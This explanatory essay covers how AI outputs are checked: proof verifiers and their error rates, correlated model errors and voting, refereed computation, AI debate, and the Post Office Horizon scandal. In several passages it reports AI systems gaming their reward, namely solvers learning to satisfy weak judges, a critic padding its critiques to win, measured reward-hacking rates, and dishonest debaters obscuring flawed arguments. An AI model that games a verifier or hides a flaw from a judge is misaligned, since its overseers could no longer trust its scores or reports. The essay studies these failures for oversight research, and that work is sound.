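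Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that judging the steps of a proof separately was no better than judging the proof as a whole. The first error in a proof may also be harmless, because models often make a slip in notation well before the mistake that ruins the argument. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, therefore had mathematicians read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

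### A second verifier for the first one's criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier for proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Experts gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list the problems it found and then give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts'.

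A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving 0 to a proof that deserves 0, even if the fault it cites doesn't exist. The researchers had experts rate the criticisms too and used the ratings to train a second verifier, which checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But those ratings came from the second verifier, and the first had been trained to raise them, so the true improvement may be smaller.

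The researchers next trained a solver to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. At first, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made it assess each proof it wrote, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A solver that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets nothing. If it says that the proof fails and correctly explains why, it gets 0.24 out of 1. It gets the full reward only for a correct proof that it also rates as correct.

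The final model both wrote and reviewed its proofs. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and reviewed each 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. A model can thus gain a good deal from judging its own work if it has been trained to do so, which the models in Lu and colleagues' study had not been.

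### How well models grade proofs

Kong and colleagues tested frontier models as verifiers in mid-2026 on 888 proofs at the level of university courses and doctoral exams. Language models had written the proofs, and experts had judged them. The last column of this table applies the acceptance formula to a solver whose proofs are valid half the time:

| Verifier | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs passed | Accepted proofs that would be valid |
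|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 61% |

Claude Opus 4.8 almost never rejected a valid proof, but it passed most of the invalid ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a proof was valid. The makers of several of these models have since released stronger ones. The test was also harder than everyday grading, because the researchers had kept plausible proofs on which another model had given conflicting verdicts when it checked them repeatedly.

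Verifiers do worse when they must also give a sound reason for rejecting a proof. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best combined score for accepting valid proofs and correctly faulting invalid ones, at 65.1 out of 100. A verifier's stated reason for rejecting a proof therefore needs to be checked too.

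GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it treated a customary omission or an unimportant choice of notation as a serious fault. It also accepted 112 invalid ones, most of which had faulty reasoning or missing parts. It rarely left out parts of its own proofs but missed 25 such structural faults in other proofs, so a model that can avoid an error can't necessarily spot it. Across 11 model settings, those that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, but their overall scores as verifiers were hardly better, because some also rejected many valid proofs.

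Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier from a much smaller model, using about 2,000 expert judgments. On 94 proofs it had not seen, it passed 81.4% of the valid ones and 23.0% of the invalid ones. When they had it judge each proof eight times and accepted only those that passed every time, 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15.0% of the invalid ones still passed. Repetition removed only about a third of the false acceptances because the verifier nearly always gave the same verdict on the same proof. If the eight verdicts had been independent, only 19% of the valid proofs and almost none of the invalid ones would have passed.

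A high score on a grading test can also come from shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marked a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle", right if the text contained a row of three dashes, and wrong otherwise. It was correct 65% of the time on a widely used set of graded proofs, better than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs often separate sections with dashes. Human graders were right only about 90% of the time on the same set, which limits how well the set can measure a strong verifier.

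*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on proving 398 theorems from recent computer science papers. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 judged each proof, and a proof was accepted if at least two approved it. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs that GPT-5.5 had written and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but ten correct proofs in a row would not be surprising even if a fifth of the accepted proofs were wrong.

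Because GPT-5.5 had judged its own work there, the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the proofs from four ways of organizing GPT-5.5's work. The number of theorems with an accepted proof hardly changed for two (101 became 103, and 93 became 96) but fell from 84 to 72 and from 96 to 84 for the others. Opus was the most lenient verifier in Kong and colleagues' table, so its rejections of these proofs deserve attention.

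A verifier can also explain its objections to the solver. GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting produced accepted proofs of 18.8% of the theorems in one run with up to ten rounds of such discussion, compared with 13.8% in ten separate attempts without feedback. Claude Fable 5 did better with separate attempts, at 14.6% compared with 9.3% with discussion. But counting a theorem as proved if any of ten attempts passes also raises the chance of a false acceptance. If a verifier passes 5% of invalid proofs and its verdicts are independent, a solver that submits ten invalid proofs has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted.

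### Training a solver against an imperfect verifier

In rejection sampling, the solver stays the same, so the verifier's error rates stay roughly the same too. They change if developers train the solver by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts its answer. With the verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a solver that is right 60% of the time earns the reward on 66% of its attempts. If it starts giving a kind of wrong answer that the verifier passes 70% of the time, training will favor that kind, because 70% is above the solver's average. The 30% figure is no guide to this, because it came from mistakes the solver made before this training.

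Training can teach a verifier to reward the wrong thing. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to judge proofs, and with one prompt, the share of its accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. They then tested it on problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Of the solutions it accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the model learned to spot signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, more than to follow the mathematics. A solver trained on such a judge's verdicts could raise its score by writing proofs that only look thorough.

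Reward hacking is when a model exploits a gap in a check to score well without doing the task. The AI security company Gray Swan tested how often current models do this in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking is therefore avoidable, but a model with a low rate in such tests may still please a judge in subtler ways. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that Astra, which had the lowest rate, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

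One defense is to keep improving the verifier as the solver changes. Shao and colleagues had their verifier review each new proof many times, and a second verifier checked any faults it reported. Confirmed faults lowered the proof's score, and the scored proofs became new training material for the verifier. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and its marks agreed well with experts' in spot checks. But if no review found a confirmed fault, the procedure marked the proof as correct. A proof with a flaw that every review missed would therefore train the verifier to accept similar proofs, and only someone outside the procedure could catch the flaw.

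Developers can also base rewards on checks that persuasive writing can't change, such as running a program or verifying a proof with a proof assistant's kernel. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents wrote research papers and reviewed one another's work. Reviews based only on the text often missed errors in the code behind the papers. Running the code and examining the data exposed flaws that those reviews had missed.

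## Settling a disagreement between two systems

When a verifier rejects an answer, someone still has to decide whether the answer or the objection is wrong. Suppose a solver is right 95% of the time, and a verifier flags 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the verifier would flag 400 of the 500 wrong ones and 475 of the 9,500 right ones. Discarding every flagged answer would therefore remove more right answers than wrong ones. But a flagged answer has a 46% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for answers overall, so it should be checked further.

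This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. Before the check, the odds that the answer is right are 19 to 1. The verifier is 16 times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, so a flag divides the odds by 16, leaving about 1.2 to 1. A flagged answer is more likely wrong than right only if that ratio, here 16, is larger than the original odds. If a verifier never flags a right answer, a single flag proves the answer wrong, however good the solver's record is. Casting out nines never flags a right answer if it is done correctly.

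Suppose a second verifier has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it. Of the answers the first verifier flagged, the second will flag 320 of the 400 wrong ones and about 24 of the 475 right ones. An answer flagged by both is right only 7% of the time, but one that the second verifier passes is right 85% of the time. If the verifiers don't err independently, the second flag may add little evidence. For example, an unusual step in a correct solution that misled the first verifier may well mislead the second. If the second check just runs the first verifier again, and it always gives the same verdict, the chance that a flagged answer is right stays at 54%.

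The objection may also come from a second solver with a different answer. Suppose one solver is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, and their errors are independent. Only the first is right on 19% of questions, only the second on 4%, and neither on 1%. So when they disagree, the first is right about 79% of the time. If their records are equally good, we know that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

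A system with a safe default can respond to a disagreement between two programs without working out which one is right. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. The Airbus A310 compared two programs that controlled its flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. The crew could still land the plane using backup procedures.

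### Majority voting

When there is no safe default, engineers can add a third system and take the majority answer. On a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong when at least two systems err. If each system errs independently 10% of the time, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

The accuracy of a majority vote depends heavily on whether the systems' errors are independent. Suppose three systems each answer 10% of questions wrongly, with half of those errors on questions that all three get wrong and the rest independent. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as if all the errors were independent. If the three always err together, voting is no more accurate than using one system.

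In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed writing several versions of a program separately and choosing the output by vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program had to read simulated radar data and determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

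Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of these shared mistakes.

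Voting would still have cut failures by a factor of at least 19. According to the experiment's counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while in an average group of three, two or more programs failed together on about 37. If the failures had been independent, that would have happened in only about 1 case, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a system dozens of times more reliable than the real one.

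Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one small problem. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli added, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could establish independence for the most critical software. Finding out whether two programs fail together once in a billion runs would take billions of runs. The question of independence matters again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of the same program.

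Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing the best model from each of several companies is therefore a less effective safeguard than it seems.

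Shared mistakes can make a vote less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap. Still, if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

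Using two checkers with independent flaws doesn't protect against someone who looks for flaws in both. The false Collatz proof, for example, got past two proof-checking kernels with unrelated bugs. A majority vote can also fail if most of the voters are dishonest, because they can agree on the same false answer.

### Finding the first step in dispute

When two machines are supposed to have run the same program on the same input but return different answers, a better method than voting can settle the disagreement. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how a customer with little computing power can get the right answer from several machines as long as at least one of them is honest.

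Suppose the program starts with 3 and doubles it eight times. Machine A reports 768 and machine B reports 728. A referee could redo all eight steps, but instead asks both machines for the number they had after step 4, halfway through:

| After step | Machine A | Machine B | Where the first difference must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 48 | Steps 5 to 8 |
| 6 | 192 | 182 | Step 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 96 | 96 | Step 6 |

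Both machines report that they had 96 before step 6. The referee doubles 96, gets 192 and rejects B's answer. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so eight steps need three questions, and a trillion need only about 40.

B can also report false halfway numbers, but this doesn't help it. The search always ends at a step where both machines report the same starting number but different results. If A has computed and reported correctly, the starting number and A's result are both correct, so the referee will find B's result wrong.

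A real program's memory may be enormous, so the machines send a short cryptographic fingerprint of it instead of the full contents. The fingerprints are enough to find the disputed step. They also prevent a machine from later reporting different memory contents for the same step, because nobody can feasibly find two different contents with the same fingerprint. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a working version for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

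The method works only if at least one machine runs the program and reports its result correctly. If the two machines report different wrong answers, the referee rejects one and accepts the other. If they report the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle. There is also no dispute if the program itself has a bug, because machines that run it correctly will agree on the wrong result.

The steps must also be repeatable, down to the last digit. Language models' calculations often aren't, because different machines add numbers in different orders and so round differently. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) solves this by making every machine add in the same order, which made a small Llama model run about 60% slower. Its referee first finds the stage of the model's training at which two machines diverged, then the single operation within it, and reruns only that operation.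 The customer must pay for at least two machines to do the same work, but the total cost is less than ten times that of running the program once. A cryptographic proof from a single machine would cost at least 10,000 times as much. *TAO* (2025) instead lets results differ within a tolerance set for each kind of operation, which avoids the slower arithmetic but could let through errors smaller than the tolerance.

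For a language model, refereed computation can show that a company ran the model it promised on the question it received, but not that the model's answer is true.

### Choosing between two models with one experiment

The same idea can help someone choose between two models when checking their predictions is expensive. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) gives the example of two models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, a laboratory may have to make the proteins and image them with an electron microscope.

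Suppose each model has a powerful advocate that knows or can find out the true results. The researcher draws a random sample of proteins and asks both advocates for the models' predictions and the true results. If the advocates agree on everything, the researcher uses their figures. If they disagree, the researcher picks one disputed figure and checks it, with a single experiment if necessary. The advocate that gave the wrong figure has lied, so the researcher uses the other's figures for the whole sample. As before, this works only if one advocate is honest.

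A random sample won't help much if the models are nearly identical. If they disagree on only 100 of a million proteins, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including none of those 100. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman therefore designed a procedure that uses the advocates to sample only the cases where the models disagree, while preventing a dishonest advocate from biasing the sample. In the simplest setting, where a prediction is either right or wrong and every case counts equally, the researcher will very probably choose a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than the better model's, say by 1% in relative terms. The researcher still needs to check only one true result.

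The advocates may have to do far more work. If they know nothing about the models in advance, the work can grow exponentially with the size of the inputs, and the paper proves that no general method can avoid this.

### Debate

Most arguments aren't programs that two machines can run step by step. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* to extend the idea to ordinary language. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Developers can then train the systems by rewarding the winner.

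*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a debate can narrow a dispute. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one of the functions in the change returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing what it does. The second objects to a single step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up the version, without reading the rest of the code.

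Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with a debate, and human judges often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Debate looked less impressive when compared with a judge who received no advice. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) reports that one of these studies found only a limited benefit from debate. In some of the other experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by supplying evidence.

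Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hidden texts. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. All judges chose between two statements before and after the arguments, so guessing would score 50%. Some of the results were:

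| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

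(The changes for people with a single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 after debate were not statistically significant.)

Debate helped people, but probably by less than the measured 16 points. The judges in that group happened to start well below 50% accuracy, so some would probably have moved toward the right answer anyway. After the debate they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Voting did better, but discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing.

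Discussion could do harm when the judges were three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges who were right but in the minority gave up their answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong and in the minority switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. In panels that mixed models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 19% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 26% of the time.

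*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, cutting false acceptances by 7 to 10 points with little change in false rejections. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, since a judge gains nothing from a critic that is no better at spotting errors. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit,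 and further rounds made no measurable difference.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can stop a solver from learning to exploit the weaker judge that rewards it. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts got worse. With a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly.

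The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a real error.

### Arguments with no decisive step

Debate works best when an honest debater can point to the exact step where the other side goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that, in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, though neither side could find the error. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

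One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove is a product of smaller numbers, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could pick a suitable number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and therefore has none at all. At least one of the two claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly how large the factors are.

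Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, who could see that it depends on a problem known to be hard. The arguments about physics in their experiments were harder to dismiss because they broke a wrong answer into many plausible claims, nearly all of them true. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who inspects 20 at random has only a 2% chance of finding the false one. An honest argument of the same length would look much the same, and a dishonest opponent could claim that it, too, must contain a mistake somewhere.

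Refereed computation avoids this problem because an honest machine has run every step of the program and can compare its results with the other machine's. An honest debater has usually reached the right answer by a different route from the other side's argument, so it has no record to compare with that argument's steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy in which a prover breaks its claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. To win, the prover must pick one of these probabilities and show that it is too high or too low. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each claim a probability of 50%. The prover would have to know something about the factors to show that either figure was wrong, so if neither side can find the flaw, the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can beat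 a dishonest prover on average without much more computing power than the prover.

Some correct arguments lose under this method. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 independent steps to be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%, those estimates give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right. The prover may be unable to show that 99.9% is too low for any single step. The method therefore accepts only arguments whose overall probability changes little when the probabilities of their steps change slightly, and an honest prover has to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when the steps rest on human judgment, which is seldom accurate to a tenth of a percent. But a long mathematical proof can depend on every one of its steps, so checking them all with a kernel is a better way to judge it than a debate.

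## When a person disputes the computer

A referee can settle a disagreement between two machines by finding the first step on which they differ, but only if the referee can see what both machines did. A person who disputes a computer's answer often can't see the computer's steps. In Britain, the Post Office relied for years on figures from its accounting system, Horizon, to accuse local branch operators of taking money. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, courts convicted about 1,000 people during the period a public inquiry examined.

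### What Horizon computed

The Post Office introduced the Horizon software across its branches in 2000, and the technology company Fujitsu operated it. According to the High Court's ruling on the software, *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019), each branch worked in trading periods of four or five weeks. Horizon started each period with the branch's cash and stock, recorded every transaction and delivery, and computed what should be there at the end. The sub-postmaster, who ran the branch, then counted what was actually there.

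Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes in £42,000 and pays out £37,000. It should have £15,000 left, so if the sub-postmaster counts £13,900, there is a shortfall of £1,100. Redoing the sum won't settle whether that money is really missing, because the recorded transactions may be wrong even if the sum is right.

In June 2017, for example, a customer paid £100 to top up an account. The first attempt timed out and the second succeeded, but Horizon charged the branch for both, as if it had taken £200. In a note on the fault, Fujitsu suggested that it might be "a user error". The log listed each button the sub-postmaster had pressed and each reply from the system, and Fraser found that it did not support this suggestion.

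Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect testified that this was deliberate. Sub-postmasters with a shortfall of less than £150 had to put the missing money in the till. Those with larger shortfalls could pay at once or, from 2005, ask for time to pay. The branch could not open for the next trading period until the sub-postmaster had completed a statement based on Horizon's figures. Sub-postmasters could dispute a shortfall by calling a helpline, but Horizon kept no record of the dispute.

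### Who held the records

To find out why a figure was wrong, a sub-postmaster would have needed several kinds of record, most of which other people held:

| Record | What it contained | Who could consult it |
|---|---|---|
| Branch reports and logs | Individual transactions, for 42 days and later 60 | Sub-postmaster |
| Management data | Copies of transactions, but not every keystroke | Post Office |
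| Audit data | Everything that happened at the counter, including keystrokes | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request |
| Fault reports and known errors | Problems that Fujitsu had investigated | Fujitsu |
| Logs of privileged access | From 2009, when Fujitsu staff logged on and off | Fujitsu |

Sub-postmasters could print their logs on till rolls, but the printout of one day's transactions in a busy branch could be as long as a large courtroom. People make more mistakes as a check gets longer, and even a perfect check would not have revealed a fault in the central systems.

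The audit data was the best evidence of what had happened, but the Post Office did not consult it in full before deciding how to handle discrepancies. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance. The Post Office corrected branch accounts more than 100,000 times a year and argued that consulting the audit data each time would be disproportionate. Fraser agreed, but saw no sensible reason not to consult it when a sub-postmaster disputed the accounts.

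A 2012 case from Lepton shows how much the choice of record could matter. The Post Office's management data indicated that the sub-postmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment. He paid the Post Office that sum but denied making the reversal and hired a forensic accountant. An investigator then checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster had not made the reversal. The Post Office would have kept money it was not owed if he had not persisted.

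Even the entries in a branch's accounts did not always come from the sub-postmaster. Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction could look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Staff used one especially powerful form of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Until July 2015 the logs recorded only when users with this access logged on and off, so nobody could tell from them what those users had changed.

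### How the court found the software unreliable

In the case brought by Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters, 555 claimants in all, the court examined Horizon as a whole before deciding individual claims. The Post Office's expert, Worden, started from estimates of overall reliability, while the claimants' expert, Coyne, started from Fujitsu's reports of particular faults. These reports were hard to obtain. According to *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, a document in the inquiry's evidence, the Post Office first denied that the log of known errors existed, then called it irrelevant, and finally said that Fujitsu controlled it.

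Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence. He found that 25 of 29 suspected bugs could affect branch accounts, and that there was evidence 22 had caused lasting errors. Even Worden accepted that there was strong evidence for at least 12. In one report from May 2000, a discrepancy of £6,343.07 had doubled to £12,686.14. In 2018, staff reported three cases in one week in which the recorded value of foreign currency sent to a branch had doubled. The Post Office objected that different faults had caused the doublings over the years. Fraser replied that this did not affect whether the accounts were reliable.

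The Post Office's lawyers also suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon bug. Fraser rejected the comparison. Even if it had been true, it would not have shown how likely it was that a bug had caused a shortfall that had already occurred. Suppose that, in a million branch accounts, software causes 100 shortfalls, and theft or human error causes 300. The chance that software will cause a shortfall in any one account is only 1 in 10,000, but the chance that software caused any given shortfall is 1 in 4.

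Fraser concluded that the original Horizon "was not remotely robust" and that the online version introduced in 2010 was only slightly better. From 2000 to 2017 there was a material risk that the software had caused a branch's shortfall. The version in use from 2017 was much more reliable. His ruling removed the main reason for assuming that the sub-postmaster was at fault, though it did not establish what had caused any particular claimant's loss.

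The public inquiry went further, finding that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors (quoted in Jones (2025), *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*). The first volume, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date for the rest of the report and described even that date as unlikely.

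Courts began overturning convictions in December 2020, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash most of the others. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that this law had quashed 611 convictions.

### The presumption that the computer was right

The law of England and Wales once put the burden of proof on whoever relied on the computer. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a computer-produced statement as evidence of a fact only with proof that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document.

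In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement, and Parliament repealed it in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the party relying on the evidence must then prove that it is reliable.

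The case for the presumption is practical. Courts handle large numbers of driving offenses and other cases that rely on computer evidence, and most of the devices involved work. The government warned in a 2025 Ministry of Justice announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow cases down. Changing the rule also would not stop a party from misleading the court about its own system.

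The case against the presumption is that defendants may be unable to obtain the evidence they need to rebut it. Solicitors Journal gives the example of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon for her shortfalls but could not identify the fault. The court convicted her of theft and sent her to prison while she was pregnant. According to the same article, the Post Office had supported the repeal of section 69, then relied on the presumption that replaced it in its prosecutions while failing to disclose Horizon's known faults.

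The presumption that a machine was working makes sense for an ordinary device if both sides can inspect it, because a lack of evidence that it failed is then some reason to think it worked. But when one side holds all the fault reports, the other side's failure to produce evidence of a fault is little reason to think there wasn't one.

Restoring section 69 might not be enough either. Flinders's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* describes convictions of people who used Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting software. One of them, Patricia Owen, received a suspended prison sentence for theft in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Investigators later found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. No court had overturned a Capture conviction when Flinders wrote in early 2026, so these cases don't prove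 that section 69 failed, but they give reason to doubt that it protected people enough.

### Where reform stands

From January to April 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It proposed that any change cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's result, but not material that a device merely records, such as messages and photographs. The boundary between the two is hard to draw. For example, the government also excluded breathalyser readouts, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a measurement.

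Solicitors Journal favors restoring section 69 or otherwise reversing the presumption. It also describes a proposal by Alistair Kelman, who wrote a guide to computer evidence, to require a standard seven-part statement about the reliability of such evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the government that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated for AI systems that work with probabilities. A language model can work exactly as designed and still give a false answer, so proof that it was "operating properly" would not show that the answer was true.

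In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice's page still promised a summary of the responses "in due course", and the presumption remained in place.

Software may start to influence which evidence defendants see. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, published in July 2026, announced plans to let police use AI to sort and summarize the material they gather. This is attractive because an average fraud case contains more than four million documents. But prosecutors must also give the defense material that could help it, and Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* (2026) warns that a harmless-looking email may matter only in the context of the whole case. If the software marks that email as irrelevant, the defense may never learn that it exists. The criminal lawyer Rebecca Smart warns in Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* of a "computer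 says no" culture in which people treat faulty output as beyond challenge.

### When people overrule a machine

A person who can overrule a machine can still accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer overrules half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. The reviewer corrects 50 answers but makes 90 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. Accuracy can also fall when a model reviews its own work.

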